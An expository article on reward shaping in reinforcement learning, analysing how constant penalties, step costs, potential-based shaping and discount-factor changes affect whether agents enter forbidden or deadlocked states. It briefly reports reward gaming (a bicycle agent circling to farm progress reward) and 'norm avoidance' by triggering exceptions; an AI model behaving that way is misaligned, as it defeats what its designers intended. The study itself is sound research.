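# Reward shaping against forbidden and conflicted states: constant penalties, discounting and their limits

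## Forbidden states, conflicted states and why reward alone does not rule them out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that controls, say, a robot, a vehicle or a game character) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes the reward to describe a task, such as reaching a hospital or winning a game. People also expect the agent to respect norms, which are rules of law, morality or custom that hold whatever the task, but the reward usually leaves these out. The agent may therefore break a norm even where it could have done the task equally well without doing so. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds or subtracts reward terms until the agent behaves differently.

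### States, policies and return

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities.

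An agent that follows a policy collects a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The first step's reward counts in full, as in Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. With γ = 1, the timing of a reward does not affect the return. This is harmless as long as every run ends, but in an endless run the sum may grow without limit.

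Because transitions can be random, we compare policies by their expected return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Several policies can therefore be optimal at once, which causes much of the difficulty in using reward to rule out forbidden and conflicted states.

### Forbidden states and conflicted states

A forbidden state is one that an agent violates a norm by entering. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose road runs through private property it may not enter. The private road is the forbidden state, and other roads lead to the same destination. If the car's software blocks it only when it reaches the property, the car must turn round and find another way. If it had learned the prohibition along with the route, it would have taken a lawful road from the start.

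In a conflicted state, every available action violates at least one norm. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) calls this a "normative deadlock" and illustrates it with a small change to the same story, making the road that leads to the private property one-way. At the end of the road, the car can either drive on, which is trespass, or reverse, which is also illegal.

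The two differ mostly in timing. A car facing a private road with a lawful turning beside it can still avoid the violation at the last moment, but a car at the end of the one-way street had its last chance several moves earlier, at the junction where it legally turned into that street. So a safeguard that checks each action can keep an agent out of an avoidable forbidden state, though sometimes by a detour, but it may let the agent move lawfully into a conflicted one. In practice, Neufeld reports that when a supervising program filtered the moves of an already trained agent in the arcade game Pac-Man, all the remaining violations took place in deadlocks. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) treats violations in Neufeld's work that happened in avoidable deadlocks as a case of "norm avoidance". It also applies the term to an agent that triggers an exception to a norm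 so as to reach its goal without breaking the norm directly.

The definitions overlap slightly. If a norm forbids being in a state at all, anything the agent does there violates the norm, so the state formally counts as conflicted too. It is useful to call a state forbidden when entering it is itself a violation, and conflicted when the agent may lawfully be there but has no lawful way to continue.

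An agent can end up in a conflicted state through no fault of its own. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that comes across broken glass. Vacuuming up the glass damages the robot, which one norm prohibits, but leaving it there neglects the duty to clean and may injure someone. The robot could not have avoided the conflict by acting differently earlier. Neufeld makes the same point with a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, where punishing the speeding would serve no purpose. If the agent's own actions produced the conflict, Neufeld suggests, one might want to punish every action available in that state so that the agent learns to avoid it. The 2022 paper leaves open how a program should tell these situations apart, and how to weigh the conflicting norms against each other is a further problem.

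### Two routes to one goal

A very small environment can show most of what reward shaping can and cannot do. Two routes lead from a start state to a goal, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. All other steps give no reward, moves always succeed, and the run ends at the goal. The forbidden route takes 2 steps, the first of which enters a forbidden state f. The clean route takes 4 steps and passes only through permitted states. The first step's reward is undiscounted, so the return is 10γ on the forbidden route and 10γ³ on the clean route.

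In the mirrored version, the clean route takes 2 steps, and the forbidden route takes 4 and again enters f on the first step.

| Version | Route | Steps | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Forbidden | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Original | Clean | 4 | 10 | 7.29 |
| Mirrored | Forbidden | 4 | 10 | 7.29 |
| Mirrored | Clean | 2 | 10 | 9 |

A clean policy is one that never enters a forbidden or conflicted state. An equal-return alternative is a clean policy that earns the same expected return as a policy that passes through a forbidden state. At γ = 1, the clean route is an equal-return alternative in both versions. At γ = 0.9, it earns 1.71 less than the forbidden route in the original and 1.71 more in the mirror, so it is not an equal-return alternative in either. Whether an equal-return alternative exists therefore depends on both the environment and the discount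 factor.

### What happens when the returns tie

At γ = 1 both routes earn 10, so both are optimal. So is a policy that flips a coin at the start and enters f on half of its runs. The calculation does not include the norm against f, so removing the norm would not change any number in the table. A maximiser is therefore indifferent between the routes. Something other than reward has to decide which one the agent takes, and there are several candidates.

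When actions tie, the code that breaks the tie can determine whether the agent enters f. Neufeld's 2024 algorithm first narrows the actions down by norms and by reward, then picks at random among those left. An agent that picked at random among the actions with the highest task reward, ignoring norms, would enter f on about half its runs. If the code instead took the first of the best actions in a list, the outcome would depend on the order in which a programmer had listed them.

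Learning can also make an agent prefer one of two equally good routes, because the agent acts on estimates, which are seldom exactly equal. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate available in the next state. Suppose that all estimates begin at 0, that each update covers half the distance, and that γ = 1. On the agent's first trip along the forbidden route, only the estimate for the step from f to the goal rises. On the second trip, the estimate for the step into f rises to 2.5. The clean route has four steps, and each trip carries value back by only one step, so the estimate for the first step stays at 0 for three trips. After four trips along each route, the estimates at the start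 are 6.875 for the forbidden route and 0.625 for the clean one, although the true value of both is 10.

An agent that takes the action with the higher estimate will enter f and keep entering it, because it rarely gets the chance to correct the low estimate for the other route. In the mirrored version the same mechanism favours the clean route, and the norm plays no part in either result.

Exploration can also lead an agent into f, whether or not the returns tie. Many learning agents take a random action with some small probability ε to learn about options they currently rate low. With two actions at the start, half of those random choices lead into f. At ε = 0.1, an agent that already rates the clean route higher still enters f in one training run in twenty. These visits end when exploration ends, whereas a tie can keep an agent on the forbidden route permanently.

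Ties also matter for verifying a system before it is used. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an obligation as holding only if every optimal policy satisfies it. By that standard the two-route example at γ = 1 fails, because one of the optimal policies goes through f. Their checking program, however, assumes a single optimal policy and enforces this with a tie-breaking rule, so its answer on this example would depend on which route the rule selected. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge the simplification and note that one could change the algorithm to require all optimal policies to pass.

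### When the clean policy earns less, or does not exist

A tie is the mildest case. The agent loses nothing by avoiding f, so the slightest disadvantage attached to f would be enough to deter it. Exact ties are probably rare outside small games and puzzles, but near-ties are not, and an agent with noisy estimates will treat them much like exact ties.

More often the clean policy earns a lower return. The running example at γ = 0.9 is one case, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give a fuller one. A drone carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital, which is worth 10 points, and loses a point in every other place. The shortest route passes over a children's playground, and the way round is almost twice as long. When they adjusted the drone's policy until it avoided the playground almost surely, its expected return fell from a maximum of 142 to slightly below 110. Here the reward favours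 the violation rather than being indifferent to it, so a better learning algorithm would only find the playground route more reliably.

The number of points an agent loses by obeying a norm can differ a good deal between versions of one task. In the Pac-Man experiments, eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points and a norm prohibits it. Neufeld used a tiny maze with one ghost, where an ordinary agent averaged 441.71 points and ate 0.851 ghosts per game. Agents trained with the norm as a second objective averaged 433.74 points and ate 0.142 ghosts, which is five sixths fewer violations with a score less than 2% lower. In the larger maze of Neufeld and colleagues, with two ghosts and more chances to eat them, an ordinary agent ate 3.7 ghosts per game and scored about 1,490. An agent trained to leave ghosts alone ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games and scored about 869. It won more often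 than the ordinary agent (93% of games against 84%), so its lower score came mainly from not eating ghosts.

Sometimes no clean policy exists. This happens in the two-route example if the clean route is closed. Randomness can also rule out a clean policy, as when wind blows the drone off course so often that no policy avoids the playground with a probability above 0.998. In a borderline case, a clean policy exists but abandons the task. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a car that must avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so the only policy certain to be clean is to stay in the garage.

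One environment can contain several of these cases. Neufeld's travelling merchant collects wood and ore and carries them to market across a map with two dangerous areas that a norm forbids it to enter. The merchant cannot reach the market without crossing the first area. It can go around the second, though crossing is more profitable. A sensible standard has to excuse entering the first area but still count entering the second as an avoidable violation.

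Requiring perfect compliance does not provide such a standard. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that if an agent maximises the probability of obeying all its norms, and obeying all of them is impossible, then every policy scores zero. Their example is a robot with a duty to keep the rooms clean at all times in a house where a person keeps making messes. A robot that vacuums all day would score the same as one that never moves. Like task reward, this objective does not distinguish better compliance from worse.

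Neufeld adapts a definition from earlier work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that avoids this. Each violation receives a fixed punishment, and the definition selects the policy with the highest task return among those that minimise the expected total of punishments. If some policies avoid all violations, it selects one of them, even if their return is far below that of policies with violations. If every policy commits violations, it selects one with the smallest discounted total of them, which in the merchant's case means crossing the first area and going round the second.

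### Two senses of "reward shaping"

"Reward shaping" has a strict and a loose sense, and Neufeld and colleagues include both when they describe it as changing the reward signal "to either guide learning or alter behaviour". In the strict sense, shaping helps the agent learn faster without changing which policies are optimal. The standard technique with that guarantee is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each reward for some function Φ of states. In the loose sense, shaping is any change to the reward, including one meant to make a different policy optimal.

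Discouraging forbidden states requires reward shaping in the loose sense. If the clean policy has a lower return than the policy that violates the norm, the violating policy is optimal, and a method that preserves optimal policies keeps it optimal. If the returns tie, such a method leaves both policies optimal. It might still steer a particular learner towards the clean route by speeding up the estimates there, but a different learner or tie-breaking rule could still lead to the forbidden state. To rule out f, the designer therefore has to change which policies are optimal, and so gives up the assurance that the agent still maximises the original task reward.

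## Subtracting a constant from every reward or return

The simplest way to alter a reward function is to subtract the same number c everywhere, in the hope that an agent with less to gain will be less willing to break a norm. A designer can subtract c once from the return of each run, but this never changes which policy is best. Subtracting c from the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends, but in a task that ends it lowers the return of long runs more than that of short ones. Neither subtraction depends on whether the agent enters the forbidden state, so at most they favour one route over another because of its length.

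### A constant off the return

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. If every run returns G − c instead of G, the new expected return is

E[G − c] = E[G] − c = J(π) − c.

Subtracting a constant c from every return lowers all policies by the same amount, so the difference between any two policies does not change. In the two-route example at γ = 0.9, the forbidden route returns 9 − c and the clean route 7.29 − c, so the forbidden route still leads by 1.71. At γ = 1 both return 10 − c and remain tied. Even with c = 1,000, which puts both returns far below zero, the agent takes the same route as before because it cannot opt out. The designer could even use a different constant for each start state, because the agent does not choose where it starts.

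A program gives reward step by step, so it has to subtract the constant c on a particular step. Subtracting it on the first step lowers the return by the full c. Subtracting it on the last step lowers the return by 0.9c on the forbidden route and 0.729c on the clean route, because discounting shrinks the penalty more on the longer route. The clean route would then have the higher return once c exceeded 10, but only because reaching the goal would then give a net loss, which the longer route delays.

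### A constant off every step

Step penalties are common because they encourage an agent to finish quickly. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) treats tasks with the same non-zero reward at every step as a standard case. If that reward is negative, the agent aims to finish in as few steps as possible, and if it is positive, to keep going as long as possible.

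In an endless task, a step cost of c takes the following amount off the return:

S = c + γc + γ²c + …

In a task that never ends, subtracting c from every reward lowers the discounted return by S = c + γc + γ²c + … Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − c and S = c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 10c. Every policy loses the same amount from every state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

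If the run ends after T steps, the sum stops at cγ^(T−1). Multiplying by γ and subtracting now leaves c − cγ^T, so the total cost is

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), or simply cT when γ = 1.

The total discounted penalty grows with the number of steps, T. At γ = 0.9 the two-step route loses 1.9c and the four-step route loses 3.439c, a difference of 1.539c. The table gives the forbidden route's lead over the clean route, so a negative number means the clean route is ahead.

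| Change to the reward | Original, γ = 0.9 | Mirrored, γ = 0.9 | Original, γ = 1 | Mirrored, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | −1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| c off the return | 1.71 | −1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| c off every step until the goal | 1.71 + 1.539c | −1.71 − 1.539c | 2c | −2c |

In the original version at γ = 0.9, each unit of step cost adds 1.539 to the advantage that any penalty on the forbidden state would have to overcome. At γ = 1, the step cost breaks the tie by 2c in favour of the shorter route. In the mirrored version the shorter route is the clean one, so a designer who tested the step cost only there might wrongly conclude that it had taught the agent the norm.

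It may seem odd that the same cost is harmless in an endless task. The explanation lies in what happens after the goal. A run that ends is equivalent to one that continues for ever in a state where every reward is 0. If the program went on charging c in that state, both routes would pay 10c in total and the lead would stay at 1.71. Most programs stop charging when the run ends, so finishing spares the agent all the later costs. At γ = 0.9, the return of a route with T steps comes to

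−10c + 0.9^(T−1) × (10 + 9c).

The first term is the same for every route. The second is the return the agent would get if the reward at the goal were 10 + 9c instead of 10. A step penalty therefore has the same effect on behaviour as a larger reward for finishing, which favours the quicker route.

Adding a bonus b to the reward for every step makes the agent prefer the longer, clean route to the forbidden one only when b exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11. The goal is then in effect worth 10 − 9b, which is negative above that same threshold. At b = 1.5 the return is 11.85 for the forbidden route and 12.45 for the clean route, but it would be 15 for an agent that could wait somewhere for ever. So if waiting is possible, no constant added to every step, positive or negative, makes the agent prefer the clean four-step route to everything else it could do.

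### Large step costs and the nearest exit

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a well-known example of the effect of large step penalties. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. In the transition model restated in AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.10*, the agent moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and at right angles to it otherwise. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. Gao's *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021) groups the optimal policies under headings such as "When life is painful", where "life" means the reward for each ordinary step.

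Solving the equations for the optimal policy, with no discounting and a cost of c for every move, gives these thresholds:

| Step cost | What the optimal policy does |
|---|---|
| Above 0 but below 0.022 | Avoids all risk of the bad exit. In the squares beside it, the agent pushes against a wall until a slip carries it away |
| Above 0.45 | Enters the bad exit deliberately from the square below it |
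| Above 1.56 | Heads for the bad exit from the start |
| Above 1.65 | Also enters the bad exit deliberately from the square to its left |

The bad exit is four moves from the start and the good exit is five. If moves never failed, the return would be −1 − 4c for the bad exit and 1 − 5c for the good one, so the agent would choose the bad exit once c exceeded 2. Slips lower this threshold to 1.56, because an agent that aims for the good exit sometimes ends up in the bad one.

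The bad exit already carries a penalty of −1, but a large enough step cost outweighs it. A step cost can therefore undo a task's penalties for forbidden states. If each step instead gives a small positive reward, the agent makes the opposite error and stays on the grid forever, avoiding both exits.

### Death and a shifted reward range

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same effect in a much more abstract setting. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it exactly. AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, since an agent that receives no further observation can take no further action. Under this interpretation,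 if the probabilities after some action sum to 0.95, the agent has a 5% chance of death. The interpretation is not part of AIXI's definition, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still presents it as one way to interpret the shortfall.

Martin and colleagues then prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the missing probability led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent therefore behaves as though death gave a reward of 0, though no designer chose that number. Their next two theorems concern a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If all rewards are non-negative and some available action has a nonzero value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

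Subtracting 1 from every reward can make an agent prefer death to living for ever. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 on every step at γ = 0.9. Living for ever is worth 5 and death is worth 0. After the subtraction, the agent earns −0.5 per step, so living for ever is worth −5, while death is still worth 0. The usual rule that such a shift leaves behaviour unchanged fails here because the reward for death does not shift with the others. A designer can restore the rule by adding death to the model as an explicit state and subtracting the same 1 from its reward, just as applying the step penalty after the goal restored the original ranking of the two routes.

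The result is less decisive for an agent that must learn about its environment. Such an agent never observes its own death, so AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero along the path it follows, even if the true risk persists. It may still believe that untried actions are fatal. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device, so that an agent capable enough to be dangerous would shut itself down, but they admit that a suicidal agent would also be a hazard.

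### Why potential-based shaping cannot deter

Step penalties distort behaviour because the agent can escape them by finishing early. Agents can exploit other added rewards in different ways. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for progress, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly without reaching its destination.

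This kind of failure led Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) to prove, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, that potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any Φ. Conversely, they proved that any other transformation, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant, may make a suboptimal policy look optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

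The proof of the first half is short. Over T steps, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate state's potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. In an endless run with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state. Potential-based shaping therefore subtracts a constant from the return gradually over the run. Like subtracting that constant all at once, this doesn't change the ranking of policies.

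In the two-route example, suppose a designer sets Φ(f) = −5 and leaves every other potential at 0. At γ = 0.9, the step into f then adds 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5 to the reward, which looks like a penalty. The step from f to the goal adds 0.9 × 0 − (−5) = 5. Because this comes one step later, it adds 4.5 to the return and exactly cancels the penalty, so the forbidden route's return is still 9. With Φ(f) = −5,000, both terms would be a thousand times larger and would still cancel.

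An agent that stays in f also recovers the penalty. Each step there adds 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, and an endless series of these, starting one step after the penalty, again has a discounted value of 4.5.

Shaping can still influence an agent while it learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Under the Q-learning settings from the previous section, with γ = 1 and each update moving an estimate halfway to its target, an agent that first tries the forbidden route ends that trip with an estimate of −2.5 for the step into f. The clean route's estimate is still 0, so an agent that never explores would switch to the clean route and stay there.

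The effect wears off as the agent explores. Three more trips through f raise that estimate to 0, then 3.125, then 5.625. After four trips along each route, the estimates are 5.625 for the forbidden route and 0.625 for the other. Without shaping they were 6.875 and 0.625, so the potential has only slowed the agent's return to f.

How long such effects last depends on the starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of each state as Φ, intuitively the best guidance a potential can offer. The agent learned quickly when all estimates started at 0, but when they all started at 1 or at −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. So an offset that doesn't change which policy is optimal can still determine whether the agent finds that policy in the time available.

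### When a run ends before the refund

The cancellation assumes that the agent eventually receives the whole refund. If a run stops after n steps, the shaped return is

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀),

as Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, set out. The term γⁿΦ(s_n) depends on where and when the run stops, so it can change which policy is optimal. They credit the formula to Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, whose solution was to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

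Suppose that entering f ended the run and gave the reward of 10 immediately. Without shaping, entering f would earn 10, against 7.29 for the clean route. With Φ(f) = −5, the agent would permanently lose 4.5 by entering f, so it would earn only 5.5 and the clean route would win. But the potential would then be acting as an ordinary penalty, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Under Grzes's rule, which would set Φ(f) to zero, entering f would earn 10 again.

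The same thing can happen by accident when a training program cuts off a run after a fixed number of steps, as many do. Müller and Kudenko note that the potential must be zero in the state where the run is cut off. Otherwise, an agent that is in f when time runs out receives a penalty that is never cancelled, while an agent that passes through f earlier receives no net penalty.

A step penalty fits the same formula. Subtracting c from every step of an endless task is equivalent to giving every state a potential of c/(1 − γ), which is 10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9. Each ordinary step then adds 9 − 10 = −1. The step into a terminal state with zero potential should add 0 − 10 = −10, but a plain step penalty subtracts only 1 there. The difference of 9 is the extra reward for finishing that appeared earlier as 9c. Müller and Kudenko use this connection to correct a previous analysis of constant reward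 shifts that overlooked terminal states.

Cipollone and colleagues deliberately leave the potentials of terminal states non-zero because they want a lasting incentive to explore in promising directions. In a task that rewards only the goal, Grzes's rule gives the same return to every run that misses the goal, however close the agent came. To avoid distorting the final policy, they train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other receives the original reward and supplies the final policy. This restores optimality for the task, but it would also remove any deterrent that the shaping created.

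### What later work adds to the theorem

The converse half of the theorem means, as Bahrpeyma emphasises, that no other form of added reward is safe for all possible transition probabilities. In a single known environment, many other changes are harmless. For example, the step cost at γ = 0.9 leaves the forbidden route optimal in the original version and the clean route optimal in the mirror. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given environment.

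Changing the potential during training does not create a deterrent either. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if the penalty for entering a state and the matching reward for leaving it use the same version of Φ. Many agents learn from stored experience, and Bahrpeyma points out that they break this condition if the program recalculates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps the old value for the state it left. The terms then no longer cancel, so the guarantee fails, and the error could as easily favour the forbidden state as discourage it.

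*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to added rewards that no potential can express. Its method, ADOPS, compares the agent's estimates of the original reward and the added reward, and adjusts the added reward only where it would otherwise change which actions are best. The paper tests ADOPS on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where agents usually need a bonus for exploring. An earlier method that takes back all such bonuses at the end of the run never scored a point there. A later correction has to be larger to make up for discounting. For the state f, a delay of one step turns 4.5 into 5, but a delay of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99 multiplies the correction by more than 20,000. All three versions of ADOPS did better than the earlier methods that preserve optimal policies, and one also did significantly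 better than the uncorrected bonus.

ADOPS permits more kinds of added reward than potential-based shaping, but it is no more useful against forbidden states. Forbes and colleagues require every action that was optimal under the original reward to remain tied for best. In the two-route example at γ = 1, a penalty on entering f would break the tie between the routes, so the ideal form of ADOPS would add back exactly that penalty.

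## Changing how much the future is discounted

A designer can change the discount factor γ and leave every reward as it is. This can alter which policy is best, but it favours routes according to when their rewards arrive, regardless of whether they are permitted. Without a penalty, lowering γ helps only if the forbidden route's reward arrives later than the permitted route's. With a penalty, lowering γ can help if the reward comes after the violation, but can harm if the reward comes before it. Designers have more control if they discount violations separately from task reward, or if they reduce future reward only after the agent enters a forbidden state. The second method backfires when the future reward is negative.

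### What "raising the discount rate" means

"Raise the discount rate" can mean two opposite things. In economics, the discount rate r is how fast value falls with delay, and the discount factor is γ = 1/(1 + r), so raising the rate lowers γ. A rate of 11% per step gives a γ of about 0.9, and a rate of 100% gives 0.5. Some reinforcement learning papers use "discount rate" for γ itself, so raising it makes the agent care more about the future. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) does this, and *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) uses "discount rate" and "discount factor" interchangeably. Talking only about raising or lowering γ avoids the confusion.

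### Lowering γ without a penalty

In the two-route example, the forbidden route returns 10γ and the clean route returns 10γ³. The difference, 10(γ − γ³), is zero at γ = 1 and positive at every γ between 0 and 1, so lowering γ from 1 turns a tie into a preference for the forbidden route. In the mirrored version, the clean route leads by the same amount, so any γ below 1 keeps the agent out of f.

A low γ can also make the agent prefer the clean route when the forbidden route has a larger reward. If the forbidden route takes four steps and gives a reward of 20, while the clean route takes two steps and gives a reward of 10, the agent compares 20γ³ with 10γ and takes the clean route once γ falls below about 0.71. But forbidden routes are often shortcuts, like the drone's flight over the playground, and lowering γ then favors the forbidden route.

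### Lowering γ with a penalty

Now suppose that the agent loses p when it enters a forbidden state and gains an extra reward G by doing so. If G arrives k steps after the violation, the agent avoids the violation when

p > γᵏG.

Lowering the discount factor γ helps here because it shrinks the delayed reward but not the immediate penalty. With a reward of G = 10 after k = 10 steps and a penalty of p = 2, the discounted reward is 3.49 at γ = 0.9. This exceeds the penalty, so the agent violates the norm. At γ = 0.8 the discounted reward is 1.07, which is less than the penalty, so the agent does not violate it.

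If the violation comes k steps after the reward, the condition is

γᵏp > G.

Here a lower γ shrinks the penalty instead. With G = 1, p = 2 and k = 10, the discounted penalty is 1.20 at γ = 0.95, enough to deter the agent, but at γ = 0.9 it falls to 0.70, less than the gain. Conflicted states can easily produce this pattern. For example, a taxi might turn lawfully into the one-way street that ends at private property, earn its fare by dropping off a passenger, and have no lawful move left ten steps later. With a low γ, the taxi would take the fare despite the later penalty.

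In the two-route example both routes lead to a delayed reward, so the effect of γ changes direction:

| γ | Forbidden route, no penalty | Clean route | Forbidden route's lead | Choice with a penalty of 2 on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Clean |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 | Clean |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | Forbidden |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Clean |

As γ falls from 1, the gap between the routes widens because the clean route's reward is two steps further away and so loses value faster. The gap peaks at about 3.85 when γ is about 0.58, then narrows as both discounted rewards approach zero. A penalty of 2 fails at every γ between about 0.21 and 0.88. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore makes this penalty fail, but lowering it further to 0.1 makes it work again, so comparing only two values of γ can mislead a designer about the effect of lowering it.

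### What a low γ costs the task

The agent avoids f at γ = 0.1, but it barely values the goal. The clean route is worth 0.01, so the agent would prefer an exit beside the start with an immediate reward of 0.02. If the exit's reward were 1 and the penalty on f were still 2, the agent would take the exit instead of going to the goal at any γ below 0.3. Between 0.3 and about 0.46, the clean route would be worth less than the exit, but the agent would still go to the goal through f.

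A lower γ sometimes improves performance on the task. An agent that plans with a model estimated from little data may overfit to noise in that data. Rathnam and colleagues describe a common remedy, discount regularisation, in which the agent plans with a γ lower than the true one. They cite a 2015 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that the resulting policy often does better than one planned with the true γ, even when both are scored with the true γ. The lower γ limits overfitting by reducing the number of policies considered, and it helps most when data are scarce. Practitioners use discount regularisation in mobile health, medicine and education.

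Rathnam and colleagues also prove a result that makes the drawback clearer. Let γₚ be the lower factor used for planning and let ε = (γ − γₚ)/γ. In an endless task, planning with γₚ gives the same optimal policy as planning with the true γ in a world with random jumps. At each step, with probability ε, the agent jumps to a state drawn from one fixed distribution, whatever action it took. The jump has the same expected value after every action, so it adds the same constant to every step, which doesn't change the optimal policy in an endless task.

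Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 gives ε = 0.44. The agent then plans as though, 44% of the time, its action had no influence on the next state. This is a poor assumption for an agent that must avoid conflicted states, because it needs to recognize when a lawful move leads to a later deadlock. At γₚ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward.

The correction also adds the most invented data where the agent already has the most real data. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 is equivalent to adding 0.8 invented observations for every real one. An action the agent has tried 100 times receives 80 invented observations, and one it has tried five times receives four, although the agent has much better reason to trust its data on the first action. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) proposed a separate ε for each state and action, equal to K/(K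 + n), where n is the number of observations and K is larger when the action's outcomes are more random. This ε falls as data accumulate.

### A separate discount factor for violations

Much of the difficulty comes from using one γ for both the objective and the constraints. Problems with side conditions are usually modelled as constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of some cost within a budget. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states that it uses the same discount factor for the objective and the constraints. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines the problem with a single γ.

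A program can instead keep two estimates for every action, one of future task reward and one of future violations, and discount them differently. Alcaraz's *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* does this and recommends γ = 1 for violations in finite tasks, which end at a terminal state or after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the agent gives too little weight to violations that are distant but inevitable. With γ = 1, a penalty of 2 would count as 2 when the taxi turns into the one-way street, however long the street was.

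Discounting violations also gives an agent a reason to postpone them. At γ = 0.9, a violation seven steps away counts as 0.48 of an immediate one, so an agent that minimised the discounted total would choose two violations seven steps from now over one immediately. With γ = 1, it would choose the single violation.

The restriction to finite tasks matters because, in an endless task, an agent that breaks a norm once an hour and one that breaks it once a year both accumulate infinitely many violations and so have the same undiscounted total.

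Using separate factors can make the agent's preference reverse as it approaches a reward, if the program adds the two estimates. Suppose a single step brings a reward of 10 and a violation with a penalty of 5, and the program discounts reward at 0.9 but does not discount violations. From ten steps away, the reward is worth 3.49 and the penalty 5, so the agent plans to avoid the violation. Within six steps, the reward is worth more than 5, so the agent plans to commit it. With a single γ, both values would shrink in proportion and the preference would never reverse. Alcaraz avoids the problem by keeping the estimates separate. His agent compares violations first and uses reward only to break ties.

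For some signals, Alcaraz's update rule passes back the worst value on the route instead of the total. To detect norm avoidance, his program records whether an exception to a norm is in force and repeats that signal on every step until the run ends. A sum would therefore make a long route look worse than a short one, even if the agent had done nothing more to trigger the exception. Using the worst value, the estimate shows whether something happens but not how often, so he suggests keeping a sum for violations whose number or duration matters.

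### Cutting the future at the forbidden state

Lowering γ everywhere has the same effect on planning as adding a fixed chance that the run ends at each step. A designer can instead apply that chance only at forbidden states. The strictest version ends the run when the agent enters f. A milder version lets the run continue but multiplies all later reward by a number δ below 1. Both are forms of state-dependent discounting.

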